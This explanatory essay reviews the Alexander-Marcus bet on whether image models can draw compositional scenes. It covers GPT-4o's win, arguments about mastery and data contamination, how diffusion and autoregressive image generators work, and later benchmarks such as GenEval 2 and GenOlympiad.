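Memory can't be the whole explanation. Readers found that GPT-4o kept drawing clocks with the hands near ten and two, whatever time they asked for. Drawing a single unusual time takes almost no memory, so the cause is more likely that most pictures of clocks show the hands in that position. The fox prompt may be hard for both reasons, since it has many parts and several are unusual.

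Readers also had some success with planning. One had ChatGPT expand the fox prompt into a fuller description before drawing it, and the picture impressed another reader. Someone else did the same, but a critic thought the key in that picture was stuck to the bottom of the raven's beak. A third reader reported that Flux, a model released in August 2024, drew the whole scene perfectly on the first try. Another said FLUX.1 failed nearly all of the bet's five easier prompts. It is hard to tell from single pictures whether a method was better or an attempt was lucky.

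### Marcus's reply

Marcus replied the day after Alexander's post. He accepted that Alexander had won and that GPT-4o was much better than DALL-E 2. GPT-4o had correctly drawn him a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball balanced on it. But he objected to Alexander's opening sentence, which described the bet as being about whether AI would "master image compositionality". Marcus argued that five successes on public prompts don't show mastery. He accused Alexander of a motte-and-bailey argument, in which someone proves a modest claim and then treats a much larger one as proved.

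Marcus's main counterexample was a request for a picture of five figures lined up on a stage: a one-armed person, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and a child carrying a donkey. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In its first picture, the man had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misdescribed its pictures when Marcus asked it to find the mistakes.

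Bad luck probably doesn't explain this failure. The first picture got three of the five oddities wrong. If the model gets each one right 40% of the time, independently, it gets all five right in about 1% of its pictures and has only about a 10% chance of passing in ten attempts. But the mistakes Marcus lists are all about how many parts a thing has. He doesn't mention any error in the child carrying the donkey, a reversal of the usual roles that is closer to what the bet tested.

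Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* that his post had already dealt with all of Marcus's objections except data contamination, and he pointed to the passage about the fox. This fairly answers the charge that he ignored harder prompts, but it doesn't justify the word "master", because a model that has mastered a skill should not lose track of a raven.

Marcus also mentioned poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test that includes a section on compositionality. Scores on the test have risen sharply since mid-2025, so that evidence is now out of date. But ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test whether a model can draw what a sentence describes, so the higher scores don't refute the stage example.

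### Data contamination and fresh prompts

The five prompts had been public for three years when GPT-4o drew them. Marcus pointed out that they could have entered its training data, and that developers can hire large numbers of subcontractors to produce examples that fix a known failure. One reader of Alexander's post suggested that text alone could have helped, such as a comment explaining that the fox, not the astronaut, has to wear the lipstick. Others replied that image models learn from captioned pictures, so plain discussion shouldn't help. The reader doubted that this was still true of GPT-4o. OpenAI says it trained the model on online images and text together, which gives that doubt some support.

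New prompts are a better test than speculation about the training data. The same reader proposed a photorealistic deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, which has the structure of the fox prompt but none of its nouns, and was convinced by the resulting picture. Another reader asked for an elephant with mascara. Someone responded with a much harder stained-glass version, in which the elephant holds a football above its head and talks to a pirate with a newspaper, but nobody seems to have graded the result. A third reader altered two of Marcus's old examples. ChatGPT stacked the coloured blocks correctly and drew a horse riding a cowboy, but it made many errors when drawing a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch set to 3:20.

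These successes make it very unlikely that GPT-4o had merely memorized the five scenes. They don't rule out heavy training on prompts of the same kind, which researchers do openly. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), which describes a training method for image models, uses 50,000 compositional prompts for training and reserves the 800 official test prompts, which are similar, for evaluation. If a model trained this way can draw any new combination of that kind, it has learned a real skill, though perhaps a narrow one.

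A few successes are also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. If a model gets two pictures right in two attempts, its true success rate could still be as low as 22%, at the usual 5% threshold. Showing in the same way that a model is right at least 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row. Marcus found half a dozen failures in under an hour, which shows that they were easy to find, but he was looking for them, so they don't show how common failures were.

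One reader suggested the bet should have required reasonable results on extra prompts of similar complexity from Gwern or someone else. Another wanted Marcus or Gwern to supply prompts that nobody had blogged about. Alexander replied that he didn't think the bet was important enough for anyone to train on, and that he had confirmed models did about as well on other prompts of the same difficulty.

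The readers' proposal was still good. If Gwern had written five prompts in 2022 and kept them secret until the test, nobody could have argued that GPT-4o had been trained on them, and it would have taken almost no effort. Somebody would still have had to judge whether the secret prompts were as hard as the public ones, and each secret set can be used only once, because publishing the results reveals the prompts.

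### Whether scaling did it

When Alexander claimed his early victory in 2022, he credited scale and normal progress. GPT-4o is a poor test of scale alone, because OpenAI also changed how its model makes pictures.

DALL-E 2 was a diffusion model, as were most of its rivals. To train one, as heise online's *Image generator from GPT-4o* explains, developers add noise to real pictures in stages, and the model learns to reverse the process. It then makes a new picture roughly as follows:

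1. A text encoder, a separate neural network, turns the prompt into a list of vectors (strings of numbers), one for each word or part of a word.
2. The image model starts with random noise. At each step it estimates how much of the current picture is noise and removes some of it.
3. While making each estimate, it feeds information from the words into every patch of the picture. In the usual design, patch *i* receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ carries the information from word *j* and the weight aᵢⱼ is high when that word matches what is forming in the patch.
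4. The early steps settle the layout, and the later ones fill in the details.

The third step can mix up the details of a prompt because a sum is the same whatever order its terms are in. The prompt's grammar can therefore affect the picture only if the text encoder has already encoded it in the vectors. For example, the vector for "lipstick" has to include the information that the fox is wearing it.

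Many models used an encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match pictures with their captions. That task seldom requires grammar. If only one caption in a batch mentions an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, it is the right one, whoever is wearing the lipstick. The vector for "lipstick" may therefore contain little information about the fox. The astronaut's face is the patch that looks most like the lipstick-wearing faces in the training pictures, so the word gets a high weight there. The patch turns slightly red, and the following steps sharpen the red into lips.

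OpenAI has disclosed the general type of GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes it as "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of the model, and in the full document OpenAI contrasts DALL-E, a diffusion model, with the new autoregressive one. An autoregressive model makes a picture piece by piece. It assigns the whole picture the probability

p(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | x₁, prompt) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁, prompt)

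so each new piece depends on the prompt and on everything already drawn. This could help with the fox, because the network that draws the picture is also a capable reader of sentences, and it can take account of the astronaut's bare lips when it reaches the fox. But that is an inference from the design, not something OpenAI has demonstrated.

At the launch, OpenAI also credited "aggressive post-training", meaning further training after the main run. It said GPT-4o could handle 10 to 20 objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight, and that it matched traits to the right objects more reliably. Its example, a grid of 16 objects, was the best of five attempts. The announcement doesn't give the model's size or the computing power used to train it, and no experiment separates the effect of the new design from the effects of more data or training.

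The rest of how GPT-4o makes images is guesswork. One of OpenAI's sample pictures shows a whiteboard on which a transformer (the type of network behind language models) passes its output to a diffusion model, which produces the pixels. The whiteboard text came from a prompt and is not a technical description, though many people would take it as a hint. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) tried to infer from GPT-4o's pictures whether the last stage was diffusion or autoregressive, and called its own diagrams of the possible designs speculation. heise online noted that the finished picture appears line by line from the top, which fits an autoregressive model but could be partly due to how ChatGPT displays it.

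Scale alone therefore can't explain the win, and the broader phrase "normal progress" is more accurate. OpenAI has disclosed nothing that resembles a hand-built model of the world, or the entirely new paradigm that Alexander's critics had thought necessary. It made GPT-4o by joining a language model to an image generator and training them together, which is close to Alexander's original guess that a better language model would solve most of the problem.

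### Image models since the bet

Newer benchmarks measure the skill with far more prompts than the bet did. The most widely used older one, GenEval, uses simple prompts, such as two objects in given colours. For their paper *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues had people grade eight models on GenEval. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, got 96.7% of the prompts right. The researchers then wrote 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, attributes, numbers and relations). One of the hardest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants.

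The best model on the new test, Qwen-Image, got 85.3% of the elements right but got every element right in only 35.8% of prompts. Most of that gap arises because each additional element is another chance for an error. If every element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, a model would get 62% of three-element prompts, 20% of ten-element prompts and 38% of all prompts entirely right. But the four newest models averaged close to zero on the most complex prompts, so accuracy on each element may also fall as prompts get longer, which would be consistent with Alexander's memory comparison. Kamath and colleagues also found that many attribute errors came from giving an attribute to the wrong object, as when lipstick appeared on the astronaut in 2022.

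Even a model that succeeds on 35.8% of attempts would pass a prompt about 99% of the time under the best-of-ten rule, if its attempts were independent. Kamath and colleagues didn't test an OpenAI image model, so their results don't show how GPT-4o would have done.

Planning in words helps some image models a lot. When a language model expanded the GenEval 2 prompts before the image model drew them, Flux.1-dev's score rose from 15.3% to 29.5%, though Gemini's barely changed. Checking pictures against the prompt during generation also looks useful. *EPIC* (2026), a method that does this, reached 90% on the original GenEval with an average of 1.65 runs of the image model per prompt, although that test is now too easy to show much about long prompts.

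The most demanding recent results come from *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), which uses 801 prompts with constraints that a grader can check exactly, such as a compass needle pointing at the setting sun, or 23 dice that add up to 131. The table gives the paper's strict score, which is the percentage of pictures that met every constraint, overall and on three of the nine kinds of prompt. GPT-Image-1 is the developer version of the image generator OpenAI launched in GPT-4o.

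| System | All prompts | Scenes contrary to common sense | Prompts needing calculation | Spatial and 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 6.5 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, with GPT-5.6 Sol rewriting the prompt | 33.0 | 33.0 | 55.8 | 12.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 23.9 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 11.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing by writing code | 40.5 | 38.4 | 58.4 | 26.7 |

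Alexander's expectation about planning was partly right. Rewriting the prompt more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score. It helped most on prompts that require working out what to draw, such as which numbers the dice should show. It didn't help with spatial prompts, where the strict score fell. A written plan can specify what belongs in a picture, but the image model still has to place it correctly.

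Hu and colleagues chose the prompts because they were hard, and warn that the scores don't represent performance on easy ones. The low scores therefore don't mean that current models fail most ordinary requests. Many of the prompts require arithmetic, physics or factual knowledge as well as compositionality.

Marcus predicted in July 2025 that people would still easily find failures of compositionality at the end of 2027, and he blamed limits built into large language models. With a year to go, his prediction looks likely to come true for image generators, but his explanation looks weaker. The highest score in the table belongs to a language model that writes a program to draw pictures instead of generating them directly, and the biggest improvement to an image generator came from having a language model rewrite its prompts.
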